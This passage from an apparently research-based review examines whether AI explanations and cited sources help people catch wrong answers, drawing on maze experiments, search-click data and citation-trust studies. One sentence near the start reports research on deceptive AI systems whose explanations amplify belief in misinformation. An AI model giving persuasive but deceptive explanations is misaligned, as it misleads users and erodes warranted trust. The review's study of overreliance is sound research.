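Explanations that sound plausible but don't reflect how the AI works can also backfire. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost at the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it gave one of these "bogus" explanations than when it gave none. Participants mostly relied on their own intuitions, perhaps because people already have opinions about the subject.

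The persuasion view requires only that explanations make wrong answers more convincing, whether or not empty explanations also persuade people. Bansal and colleagues' experiment is much better evidence for this than the placebo studies are. Someone could also use explanations to deceive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that deceptive systems that explain their answers can amplify belief in misinformation.

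### Explanations help when they make checking cheap

Two of the researchers who worked with Bansal later proposed a reason for the mixed results. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Someone deciding whether to accept a recommendation needs to know whether this particular answer is right.
2. If the explanation doesn't help them find out, they can either trust the AI or solve the problem themselves. Neither lets the pair do better than both the person and the AI alone.
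3. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer. They do not show that the answer is right.
4. A wrong answer can have plausible grounds, and a right answer can have bad ones, so seeing the grounds often doesn't settle the matter.
5. Explanations will therefore produce complementary performance only when they let people verify the answer, and do so for much less effort than solving the problem.

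Their favourite example is a maze. Suppose an AI says that there is a way from the entrance to the exit. Without an explanation, the user has to solve the maze to check this. If the AI draws its path, the user only has to check whether it crosses a wall. Computer science has many problems like this, in which finding a solution may take a very long time but checking one is quick.

Suppose an AI wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence praising the special effects. The highlight may accurately show what influenced the AI, but the reviewer goes on to complain about the characters and concludes that the film was terrible. To discover this, the user has to read the whole review, which is the job the AI was supposed to help with. A highlighted sentence works much better for a question such as where Einstein was born, because a single sentence from a trusted source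 can answer it.

Verification also depends on the question. A path through a wall shows that the AI's route is illegal, but not that the maze has no legal route. If the question were which of three exits is closest, a path to one would not show that the other two are further away. Fok and Weld predict that the shortest paths to all three exits would produce complementary performance here and that a path to only the chosen exit would not, though they had not tested this.

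In some tasks, no explanation can help the user verify the answer. For example, a judge can't confirm from the file whether a defendant will reoffend. Even where verification is possible, the user has to know enough to recognize a correct solution. Fok and Weld treat verification as a matter of degree, and think that a path covering 90% of the maze would probably be useful.

Under this theory, faithfulness matters much less for individual decisions. If an AI finds a route by some obscure method and invents a tidy justification, the user can still check the route. A faithful list of the model's numerical weights might be useless for checking it. This is close to Sarkar's argument that users need a case they can assess, though Fok and Weld are stricter about what counts as useful. They accept that faithful explanations can help developers find faults in a model.

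To support the theory, Fok and Weld tabulated 29 results from earlier studies. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and people and AI achieved complementary performance in all five. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no complementary performance. The remaining three did, but people also achieved it there without explanations, using only the AI's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is impressively clean, although the results were already available when Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification. Complementary performance is also a high bar. The mushroom explanations could prevent some mistakes, and be worth having, even if the person and app together didn't outperform both the person alone and the app alone.

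### Effort and reward in the maze

One of the five successes was a set of maze experiments by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. The researchers start from the idea that people weigh, perhaps unconsciously, the effort of checking an answer against what they would gain from doing so. On this account, overreliance is a choice based on that comparison rather than an unavoidable human weakness.

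Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and, in most of the experiments, was right exactly 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot tests. In the main explanation condition, the AI's path appeared as a highlighted line on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the line went through a wall. The researchers ran five studies with 731 people in total, some of whom they counted in more than one comparison:

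| What the researchers varied | People compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without the highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes (50 × 50), but not detectably in small or medium ones |
| Highlighted path or written directions ("left, up, right…") | 340 | People overrelied more with written directions |
| How obvious the AI's mistake was | 286 | Overreliance fell to zero when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
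| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | People overrelied less for 50 cents |
| How much pay people would give up to get the path | 76 | They gave up more in harder mazes, and more for the highlighted path than for written directions |

The maze-size results fit the theory fairly well at the extremes. In a 10 × 10 maze, people can find the exit almost as easily as they can follow the AI's line, so the line saves them little work. In a 50 × 50 maze, it saves them a lot. Vasconcelos and colleagues also predicted an improvement in the medium mazes but did not find one. They suggest that these mazes were not hard enough, which may be true, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results.

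The written directions contained the same route as the highlighted line, but people had to trace it word by word. An exploratory analysis found no difference in overreliance between people who saw these directions and people who saw no explanation. Under the persuasion view, the directions should have increased overreliance, because the mere presence of an explanation would make the AI more convincing.

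The zero for the blue path is weaker evidence than it looks, because only 15 people saw that version. Still, it is hard to see why anyone would accept a route when the display clearly marked where it went wrong. The larger problem is that the researchers made every explanation accurate, so anyone who followed the line carefully would find the error in a wrong answer. A real AI can give a wrong answer with an explanation that has no obvious flaw. The mazes were also low-stakes, and some participants enjoyed them, so people may behave differently when checking is dull.

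Vasconcelos and colleagues use the same theory to explain Bansal's results. They suggest that the review task was too easy for highlights to save much work, and that the arguments about logic questions took too much effort to understand. Both suggestions are reasonable, but unless researchers measure effort in advance, they can use the theory to explain almost any result by attributing a failure to either an easy task or a difficult explanation.

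### When a check is worth making

A simple formula shows how these costs interact. (The formula and figures are the author's own illustration, not a model from the studies.) Suppose that a user will accept an answer unless a check reveals a mistake. Checking is worthwhile when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the AI's accuracy, *d* is the chance that a check catches a mistake if there is one, *L* is the loss from accepting a wrong answer, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left side is the average loss that one check prevents.

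A shopper might ask a chatbot whether a $10 cable fits their laptop. The shop doesn't accept returns, so *L* is $10. To check the answer, the shopper has to find the laptop's specifications and make sense of them. They would notice a mistake half the time, so *d* is 0.5.

| AI accuracy (*p*) | Value of a check when *d* = 0.5 | Value of a check when *d* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2.50 | $5.00 |
| 0.9 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
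| 0.99 | $0.05 | $0.10 |

If the check takes three minutes and the shopper values their time at $20 an hour, it costs $1. This is a good deal when the AI is right half the time, but a bad one when it is right 90% of the time. The shopper will then accept every wrong answer, and an experimenter would record overreliance, but skipping the check is still sensible. (Fok and Weld would prefer to judge reliance by whether the strategy was sound, not by how each answer turned out.)

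An explanation can make the check worthwhile again at 90% accuracy. If the chatbot links directly to the line that lists the laptop's ports, the check might take 30 seconds and cost 17 cents. A display that made mistakes easier to see would raise *d*, as the blue path did in the maze. The 50-cent bonus raised *L* by making a wrong answer more expensive.

The formula also covers persuasion, because users act on their own estimate of *p*. Suppose a fluent explanation convinces the shopper that the AI is 99% accurate when it is 90% accurate. Checking costs 17 cents and is worth 50 cents, but the shopper thinks it is worth 5 cents and skips it. So the same explanation could make checking cheaper and people less inclined to do it.

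As AI systems become more accurate, each check is worth less. At 99% accuracy, even the 30-second check is no longer worth doing for a $10 cable, though a check would be worth $5 if a mistake cost $1,000. Experiments may therefore be a poor guide to ordinary use. In the study by Palod and colleagues, half of the AI's answers were wrong, so a check would catch five times as many mistakes as it would with an AI that is right 90% of the time. The formula also leaves out the chance that a careless check leads someone to reject a right answer, which may be important.

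### Where the views part

The three views predict different things on several points that researchers can test:

| Question | If explanations inform | If explanations persuade | If cheap checking is what matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people look at explanations and sources? | Yes, closely enough to notice bad grounds | A glance may be enough to reassure them | Mainly when looking costs little or a mistake costs a lot |
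| Does looking improve discernment? | Yes | No, they accept more right and wrong answers | Yes, if what they see can settle the answer |
| Do people understand what they see? | They need to grasp the AI's grounds | They may only feel that they do | They need to be able to test the answer, but not to know how the AI works |
| Can design improve the result? | Yes, with clearer and more faithful explanations | Perhaps, with prompts that make people think before they accept | Yes, by making checks quicker and mistakes easier to see |
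| Which measurements would be convincing? | Fewer wrong answers accepted, without more right ones rejected | More wrong answers accepted than with no explanation | Overreliance that changes with effort and reward |

Some of the evidence fits more than one view. The mushroom studies are usually cited as evidence that explanations inform users, but a nearest-neighbour photograph also gives people an easy check, because they can compare it with the mushroom in front of them. People found heat maps, which only show the parts of the image the model relied on, harder to use. This favours the view that explanations help by making answers easy to check. The labelled heat maps fit that view less well, because they also describe the model's reasoning, yet they seemed to help in the cases where the researchers expected them to.

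The persuasion and easy-checking views conflict most clearly over explanations that are hard to check. Written directions through a maze did not increase overreliance, but short arguments about logic questions made people less accurate when the AI was wrong, perhaps because the arguments made a case for the answer while the directions only listed turns. If so, the logic questions are the better guide to chatbots, which usually argue for their answers.

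## Whether people open sources and read explanations

People have to read an explanation to be informed by it, but a row of links may persuade by reassuring someone who never opens one. Researchers have measured how much people look at sources and explanations in several ways, from recording the web pages they visit at home to tracking their eyes in a laboratory. Most of these records show people opening few sources, though there are exceptions. It is harder to establish why people open so few.

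### Clicks on sources in everyday search

In 2024, Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many of its search results, with links to some of the sources. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) draws on data from 900 American adults who let an app record the web addresses they visited in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 Google searches produced an Overview. The typical Overview was 67 words long, and 88% of Overviews cited three or more sources. Participants clicked on a cited source in about 1% of their visits to pages with an Overview.

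In Pew's study, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an Overview and 15% without one. They were also more likely to stop browsing after seeing an Overview (26% against 16%), although Pew counted anyone who left the browser for five seconds as having stopped.

The 1% is approximate. Pew inferred each click by comparing the next address a person visited with the links on the results page, which it collected by rerunning the searches in April. When people made the original searches in March, Google may have shown them a different Overview or none. Pew also collected only the first three sources of each Overview, so it missed clicks on any others. But when a page appeared in both the Overview and the ordinary results, Pew credited the click to the Overview, whichever link the person had used.

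Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues at Pew (2026) add in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* that a phone may show no sources until the user taps "Show more", so some people who seemed to ignore the sources may never have seen them. Still, these errors would have to be very large for people to be opening sources often.

People also vary widely around the average. In Chapekis and colleagues' statistical model, a typical panel member would click on a result after about 6% of simple searches with no Overview. The rate would be about 25% for someone one standard deviation more inclined to click, and about 1% for someone one standard deviation less inclined.

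Pew's data can't show that Overviews cause people to click less. Google tends to produce them for long searches and questions, and people may not need to open a page for those anyway. After Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and differences between people, people still clicked less when an Overview appeared, but the difference could have other causes.

In an experiment reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) recruited 1,065 people in the United States to install a browser extension for two weeks. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of this group noticed no change or were unsure. On searches where Google produced an Overview, people who could see it made 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search, compared with 0.61 for people who could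 not. The share of searches with no outside click was 72% with the Overview and 54% without. Agarwal and Sen's later summary in ProMarket gives a slightly larger effect. On searches that produced no Overview, the two groups behaved almost identically.

The experiment shows that an AI answer makes people open fewer pages overall. It does not give a separate rate for an Overview's sources, because its count of outside clicks includes both those sources and the ordinary results. People who could see Overviews were no more satisfied with their searches than people who could not.

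Agarwal and Sen studied active desktop users, and the extension recorded their clicks directly. These users clicked on something in 28% of searches with an Overview, about three times as often as Pew's panel. Click rates evidently depend a good deal on whom researchers study and how they count clicks.

Readers clicked on sources much more often on a newspaper's website. In late 2024, The Washington Post ran an experiment with 37,561 readers who used its search box. Some saw the usual list of articles, and others also saw an AI answer above it that cited up to five articles. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed the records in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*. Readers who received AI answers went straight on to a cited article after about 14% of their searches, including times when they reached it through the usual list.

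The difference from Google's 1% is probably due in large part to what people wanted. Someone searching a newspaper's archive is usually looking for an article to read, and the link leads to another page of the same site. As Lee and colleagues point out, readers may click to verify an answer, get more detail or fill a gap. The higher rate therefore doesn't show that newspaper readers were checking answers more. The share of searches followed by a click on an ordinary result also fell by 21 percentage points, so here too the AI answer reduced the number of articles people opened per search.

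### Questions and objections in chatbot logs

Chatbot users can question an answer without opening a source, and Biswas and Lin looked for this in their chatbot logs. Their main analysis covered the 368,644 of 489,283 answer-and-reply pairs in which the answer contained something checkable and the reply engaged with it. In 28.7% of these pairs, the user visibly checked the answer, as in "Are you sure?", or challenged it, for example by offering a correction.

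To test the language model's labels, one person classified a sample of the pairs without seeing the labels, and agreed with 89% of the checking labels, 92% of the challenging labels and 81% of the accepting labels. This suggests that the model was usually right about the cases it found, but the test didn't measure how many it missed. No second person reviewed the sample, so it is unclear how far two people would agree on the difference between checking and challenging.

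The 28.7% is much higher than the 1% from Google, but the two figures measure different things. The logs include only answers that users replied to, so they leave out anyone who read an answer and closed the window. They also count asking a question in the chat as checking, which takes only a few seconds. For example, they would have counted the New York lawyer who asked ChatGPT whether one of its court cases was real. Asking in the chat may be a weak check, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim.

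Questions and objections also clustered in certain conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five qualifying exchanges, users checked or challenged the AI more than 70% of the time. These conversations were more common in technical help (14.0%) and information seeking (12.4%) than in writing (5.2%). One possible reason is that users notice when a program crashes but may not notice when a paragraph is mediocre.

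Chatbot users may also have had few sources to open. Biswas and Lin found wording that invoked research, experts, reports or some other authority in 31.9% of the qualifying answers, but only 1.33% contained a written web address. The first figure comes from matching phrases, and in a check of about 20 matches, only two thirds were correct, which would reduce the share to about 21%. The second is probably too low as a measure of what users saw, because saved conversations can lose the panels in which a chatbot lists its sources. Saved answers from Perplexity, a search service that cites sources, contained written addresses only 0.5% of the time.

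Users were more likely to question answers that included a web address. After adjusting for conversation topic and some other features, the ratio of checking to accepting was 1.7 times as high as for answers without an address, and the ratio of challenging to accepting was 1.9 times as high. This is some evidence against the idea that links make people accept answers without question. But chatbots may be more likely to include links when the subject is disputed or the user has already asked for evidence.

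### When people have to judge the answer

Outside the laboratory, many people don't much care whether a particular answer is right. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) gave 12 undergraduates a reason to check by asking them to evaluate the accuracy of AI answers. The students asked nine AI systems questions, such as why leaves change colour in the fall, and studied each answer. The researchers didn't mention the references, but recorded how often students clicked on one or moved the cursor over it.

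Hover and click rates stayed below 25% for every system. ChatGPT had the highest rates, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. The students were still mostly satisfied, with average ratings usually above 4 out of 5. This was true even of systems with poor references, such as Qwen, whose references Ouyang and Narechania had rated the least accurate of the nine.

Researchers who studied 12 students concluded that the students cared more about whether an answer was plausible than about whether a source confirmed it. That seems likely, but a weak reference doesn't make an answer wrong, and a student who already knows why leaves change colour can judge the answer without a reference. The differences between systems also mean little with so few students. In a larger experiment by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source.

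People may pay little attention to explanations even when they are already on the screen and need no click. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), who also ran the Eurovision experiment, found signs of this by accident. They asked people online to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using data such as the students' grades and debts. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right 11 times out of 15. Most participants also saw an explanation of which data had mattered most, shown as highlighting in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

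In one case, the researchers hid an attention test in the explanation, instructing participants to choose the wrong answer, which contradicted both the data and the AI's suggestion. Of the people who took this test, 87% failed, though they had all passed an ordinary attention test in the questionnaire.

Spillner and colleagues at first suspected that hardly anyone had taken the study seriously, but participants' first choices were right 65.5% of the time and their final choices 72.3%, about as accurate as the AI itself. The researchers then noticed that the test had come in the easiest of the 15 cases, and that everyone who took it had already chosen the answer the AI went on to suggest. Across the whole study, people spent 54% as long on their final choice when the AI agreed with them as when it disagreed.

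Spillner and colleagues suggest that people skip the details of an explanation when the task is easy and the AI's suggestion doesn't surprise them. The 87% is therefore a poor estimate of how many people ignore explanations in general. It may be too high even for that one case, since some participants may have read the strange instruction, assumed it was a mistake and ignored it.

### How long people look

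Reading time is a finer measure than clicks, but not always more informative. In the study of student dropouts, participants who saw a text explanation took four times as long to make their final choice as those who saw no explanation. Those who saw a bar chart took about three times as long, and those who saw highlighting took about twice as long. Spillner and colleagues attribute much of this to the format, because a paragraph takes longer to read than a coloured table.

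People who took longer didn't make better decisions either. Those who made their final choice in under two seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those who took more than 20 seconds. People presumably spend longer on cases they find hard, so this difference isn't good evidence that reading made their decisions worse.

Eye-tracking can distinguish looking at an explanation from looking at anything else. *Toward Personalized XAI* (Conati, Barral and colleagues, 2019) used it with a tutoring program that teaches an algorithm for solving constraint problems, such as sudoku, where each choice limits the others. When the program predicted that a student was not learning well, it gave a hint with a button labelled "Why am I delivered this hint?" The button led to up to six pages on how the program had assessed the student and chosen the hint.

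Of the 30 students who had the explanation button and received hints, 24 used it at least once. Those 24 opened the explanation for three quarters of their hints on average. They looked at it for an average of 38.5 seconds per hint, with a range of 0.65 to 140 seconds. Students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking, tended to look longer. The six who never pressed the button said either that the hint was clear enough or that they hadn't wanted a hint.

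This is far more reading than anyone has found with chatbot sources. The setting probably explains some of it, since the students were in a paid study that lasted up to three hours, with an eye-tracker on the screen. The subject may also have helped. About two thirds of the pages they opened explained why they had received the hint or why the program predicted they would learn less than others, and most people would want to know that about themselves.

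Bahel, Sriram and Conati recruited only students who scored low on both need for cognition and conscientiousness for a follow-up study, *Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics* (2024). Of the 16 students given the original button, 7 opened an explanation. For another group, the first page of the explanation appeared automatically with each hint, and a message encouraged students to stay if they tried to close it early. This group looked at explanations for an average of 34.1 seconds per hint, compared with 6.6 seconds for the button group.

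The extra attention to the automatic page did not last. Students mostly looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first three times it appeared, and for 5 seconds or less after that. Some of the decline is surely sensible, because much of the page stayed the same from one hint to the next.

Two students in the button group spent far longer reading than anyone else, about three and four minutes per hint on the later pages, and both learned very little. The group with automatic pages did learn more than the button group, so Bahel and colleagues did not find that reading was useless. But a student who looks at a page for four minutes may be stuck, even though an eye-tracker would record close attention.

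### What each measure can show

All of these measures record something close to checking, but none records checking itself.

| Measure | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Click on a source | The person opened the page | Whether they read it, and whether they wanted to test the answer or just read more |
| Hover over a link | The cursor rested on the link, which may have opened a preview | Whether they looked at the preview or were only moving the mouse |
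| Time before deciding | How long they had to read and think | What they were doing, and whether the case was hard or the text was long |
| Gaze | Which part of the screen they looked at, and for how long | Whether they understood it or used it |
| Reply to a chatbot | They openly questioned the answer | Whether they checked it silently or elsewhere |

A missing click is especially hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues note that a reader who opens nothing may be satisfied with the answer or may have lost interest. The reader may also have already known the answer, or recognized the name of a trustworthy source and seen no need to open it. Spillner and colleagues say that when a language model provides sources or a reasoning trace, they themselves often take the presence of a source into account without paying much attention to its content.

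### Neglect, economy or other checks

The harshest interpretation is that people neglect explanations because they are content with a plausible answer. The students in Ouyang and Narechania's study are the best evidence for this, since their whole task was to judge accuracy. The Google figures are weaker evidence because many searches are trivial. Someone checking when the post office closes has little reason to open three sources.

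Skipping a check can also be reasonable when a mistake would do little harm or the AI is usually right. The study of student dropouts fits this explanation well. If the participants and the AI made mistakes independently, then given how often each was right, the AI would be wrong in about 16% of the cases where it agreed with a participant's first choice and about 41% of the cases where it disagreed. People who focus on disagreements would then be looking where the AI's mistakes are most common.

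Reading explanations only when the AI's answer is surprising has two weaknesses. First, people and AI systems probably find some of the same cases hard, so agreement is less reassuring than the calculation suggests. People who use this strategy will miss the mistakes they share with the AI. Second, they need an opinion of their own to compare with the AI's. People often ask chatbots about things they know nothing about, so a wrong answer may surprise them no more than a right one.

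Other people may be checking in ways that these records don't show. In *Effects of AI and Logic-Style Explanations on Users’ Decisions*, Cau, Hauptmann and colleagues asked 659 people to identify handwritten digits and 665 to judge whether reviews were positive or negative, with an AI's help. Both groups relied mainly on the digit or review itself, and less on the AI's prediction or explanation. Someone who can see that a digit is a 7 doesn't need the AI's explanation. Users can't check a chatbot's answer about the population of Brazil just by looking at it, but they can search again. At The Washington Post, readers with AI answers were 11 percentage points more likely than other readers to follow one search with another without opening an article in between. Some of them may have been testing the answer, though others were probably curious about something else.

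There is strong evidence that people seldom open sources, but not about why. If people were saving effort sensibly, they would open sources more often when an answer was wrong or a mistake would have serious consequences. The Google and newspaper records don't include the accuracy of the answers or the stakes, so they can't show whether people do this. Objections are concentrated in technical conversations, where users often find out quickly that an answer doesn't work, and this slightly supports the idea that people are saving effort sensibly.

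Whatever the reason, the low rates are a problem for the view that explanations inform people, at least where the explanation consists of links. People who never open a source can't learn from it that an answer is poorly supported. The low rates fit the other two views better, because a link can persuade people who don't click it, and people who weigh the effort of checking will often decide not to. To tell those two views apart, researchers need to compare the decisions people make with and without sources.

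## How cited sources change trust and reliance

In some experiments comparing answers with and without sources, people reported more trust in the answers with sources, even when the sources were bad. In another, sources made people less likely to accept wrong answers. These results can both be true because the experiments measured different things and used sources of very different quality.

### Links and self-reported trust

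In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 people in the United States answers to nine search queries on public affairs, such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. The answers came from the feature that Google now calls AI Overviews. Li and Aral randomly assigned participants to six groups that saw the same text presented in different ways. One group of 814 saw the text alone, labelled as AI-generated, and another of 785 saw it with clickable links.

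After each answer, participants rated on seven-point scales how much they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged the five ratings into a trust score. Links raised this score by 0.091 points and willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.121 points.

These effects are small. In another group, a note that few users had found an answer helpful lowered trust by 0.213 points compared with a note that most had. The effects of links are also less certain than they appear in the main analysis, which counts nine ratings from one person as if they came from nine people. In a stricter test, Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group labels 500 times and found differences at least this large in 3% of the reshuffles for trust and 4.4% for sharing. Links probably did raise trust slightly.

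Li and Aral also claim that bad links raised trust as much as good ones. For seven of the nine answers, they made a second version with a bad link, and each participant in the links group saw three of these versions. The link was broken in five of them and led to an irrelevant page in the other two. Trust was 0.021 points lower with a bad link than with a good one, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

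However, the researchers replaced only one link per answer. People didn't react to a single bad link, but they might still distrust an answer whose sources were all useless. Many participants may never have discovered the bad link, since people who saw links spent only about six seconds longer on each page than people who saw none, and made about one extra click for every three pages.

Another part of the experiment gives better evidence that links can make a bad answer more convincing. Li and Aral left two answers out of the comparison of good and bad links because Google's original versions already had errors. One of them, on how governments fight inflation, included measures against deflation, the opposite problem, and cited an article about fighting deflation. Links significantly raised trust on only three topics, and inflation was one of them, although anyone who opened that article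 would probably have noticed the mistake. The persuasion view predicts this result, but it comes from only one answer.

### Random citations and the people who checked them

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations, depending on the participant's group. Some participants got relevant citations that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random ones taken from earlier participants' questions. Average trust was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

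Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is thin. In their regression, answers with relevant citations scored 0.39 points higher than answers with none, and answers with random citations scored 0.27 points lower than those with relevant ones. That puts random citations only about 0.13 points above no citations. The regression doesn't test this difference, and judging by the margins of error on the other two figures, it could easily be chance.

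The average gap of 0.27 points in trust between relevant and random citations is also odd. Each citation appeared as a bracketed number, and participants saw the web address only if they moved the cursor over it. They did this for just 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, so about 90% of the time they could not tell a random citation from a relevant one. To produce the whole gap through the checked answers alone, random citations would have had to lower trust in those answers by nearly three points. Part of the gap is probably a chance difference between the groups, such as more generous raters in one of them. This analysis, too, treats repeated ratings from the same person as independent.

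Participants who checked a citation rated the answer lower. Perhaps the web address disappointed them, or they checked because they already had doubts. Ding and colleagues expected doubts to lead to checking, based on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The data don't show which came first, because participants chose whether to check. Men, liberals and people in cities checked more often, so those who checked may have differed from the other participants in further ways that affected their ratings.

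Trust in answers whose random citations participants checked averaged 7.55, not significantly below the 7.73 for answers with no citations, although random citations should have lowered trust the most if seeing the sources lowered it at all. Trust also did not fall significantly on the questions that followed a check. But there were few checks to analyse, and moving the cursor over a citation number is a weak sign of checking. In the group with five citations, 59 of 101 people did it at least once, compared with 24 of 96 in the group with one, perhaps partly because five numbers are easier to cross by accident. To find out whether checking itself lowers trust, researchers would need to ask a randomly chosen group to open the sources.

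### Sources that nobody opens

People also seem to favour answers with more citations when they compare two side by side. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found this tendency in about 12,000 votes from a public website where people typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed AI search systems and chose the one they preferred. For about 800 conversations, the researchers had a language model judge whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Irrelevant citations (coefficient 0.273) were associated with winning votes almost as strongly as supporting ones (0.285).

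This suggests that many voters noticed the citations without reading them. But the systems that cited more pages may also have written better answers, and Miroyan and colleagues stress that their analysis shows only correlations.

*When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) came closest to testing the mere appearance of sources, because its participants couldn't open any. Each of 5,151 American AI users saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The screenshot showed source icons below the answer, an indication of the AI's confidence, both, or neither.

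People who saw only source icons trusted the chatbot more than people who saw its confidence as a percentage, but not significantly more than people who saw the answer alone. This counts against the idea that sources are very persuasive just by being there. It doesn't contradict Li and Aral, though, because only about a thousand participants saw either the icons alone or the answer alone, too few to reliably detect an effect as small as the one Li and Aral found.

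Participants in the experiment also had trouble telling right answers from wrong ones. They rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 out of 5 and wrong answers at 3.63, although one wrong answer advised watering a snake plant every day. Once Warren and colleagues told participants whether the answer was right, the display no longer had a significant effect on trust.

In separate interviews, one person said that a link made it seem as if the AI had really done some research. People may therefore take a link as a sign of effort without checking what the effort produced. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) also hints that sources can influence people who don't open them. The study compared four layouts with 394 participants, and clicks were rare in all four. Participants' agreement changed more when a sidebar lined up sources with the text, and no other layout had this effect.

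### When sources can reveal a mistake

Unlike these studies, Kim and colleagues' experiment measured whether people accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones. Its 308 participants saw answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Half of the answers were wrong, and each came with an explanation, sources, both or neither. Participants could open the sources but were asked not to search the web, and they received no feedback during the task on whether they were right.

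The researchers collected sources from Perplexity and attached three, chosen at random, to each response that was meant to have them. All the sources were real and relevant, and they tended to be accurate even when Theta's answer was wrong, so people who opened them had a fair chance of finding the mistake. The explanations came from ChatGPT and were not based on these sources, but the sources could still help someone check the answer.

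| What Theta showed | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Rating of Theta's justification when it was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 2.81 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.51 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 3.90 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.44 |

When shown only the answer, people agreed with Theta more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong. The wrong answers therefore tended to sound more plausible.

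Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers, as the persuasion view predicts. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers by about 6 percentage points and reduced agreement with wrong ones by 10, so people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This fits the views that explanations inform people or make checking easy.

When people saw both an explanation and sources, the combination most like an ordinary chatbot answer with links, they agreed with 76.9% of wrong answers, close to the 78.2% when they saw only Theta's answer. Sources alone had reduced agreement with wrong answers, but adding an explanation largely cancelled that effect. People who saw both were also more confident in their final answers than when they saw only Theta's answer (5.61 against 4.92 out of 7 when Theta was wrong), and far fewer wanted to ask a follow-up question (26%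 against 65%).

The responses with sources alone help explain why the studies seem to conflict. When Theta was wrong, sources made people less likely to agree with it, even though they rated its justification more than a point higher. If Kim and colleagues had collected only ratings, they might have concluded, like Li and Aral, that sources make answers more convincing. Ratings and behaviour also diverged in *PaperTrail*, where a display of claims and evidence lowered trust without a detectable change in reliance.

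Participants' comments suggest that they used sources in two ways. Forty-five people wrote that they had rejected Theta's answer when the sources contradicted it, so they were checking the sources. Twenty-nine wrote that they had rejected its answer when it gave no sources, so they took a missing source as a warning. Missing sources were easy to notice because everyone saw some responses with sources and some without. Treating them as a warning would have made people reject more of the answers without sources, both right and wrong. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much sources help people accept right answers and understate how much they help people reject wrong ones.

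### What clicking adds

Participants opened at least one source for 318 (26%) of the 1,232 responses that included sources. Most participants never opened any, but 45 opened a source every time they could. The table shows how often participants answered correctly.

| | Theta was right | Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No sources available | 72.7% | 19.5% |
| Sources available, none opened | 74.8% | 24.2% |
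| At least one source opened | 81.7% | 37.0% |

When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were correct 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but didn't open them. Opening a source didn't necessarily cause this difference, because people chose whether to click, and those who did may have been more careful or knowledgeable to begin with. They also spent about twice as long on the question.

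Clicking may not explain all of the benefit of sources. When the AI's answer was wrong, people were about 8 points more accurate with sources than without. If people who clicked would otherwise have done no better than anyone else, responses with a click account for only a little over half of this improvement, and the rest came from people who didn't open the links. They may have been better at those questions anyway, or seeing links may have made them more careful, but the data can't show which.

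Even people who opened a source accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time. Finding the relevant line on a web page takes work, and some people may have opened a page and given up. But sources sometimes helped people correct a mistake they had already accepted. In the earlier think-aloud study, one participant believed ChatGPT's answer to a puzzle about grains of rice on a Go board until a source showed that ChatGPT had got the size of the board wrong.

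As in the study by Ding and colleagues, people who checked sources gave lower ratings, but here there is some evidence that what they read was part of the reason. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source rated its justification 0.79 points lower than people who didn't, compared with only 0.25 points lower when it was right. People opened sources about equally often in both cases, so they don't seem to have clicked mainly because they sensed a mistake.

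Participants clicked on sources equally often whether Theta's answer was right or wrong, which is evidence against the idea that people save effort by checking only the answers that need it. However, the questions were chosen for having plausible wrong answers, so it would have been hard to tell which answers needed checking.

### Contradictions on the screen

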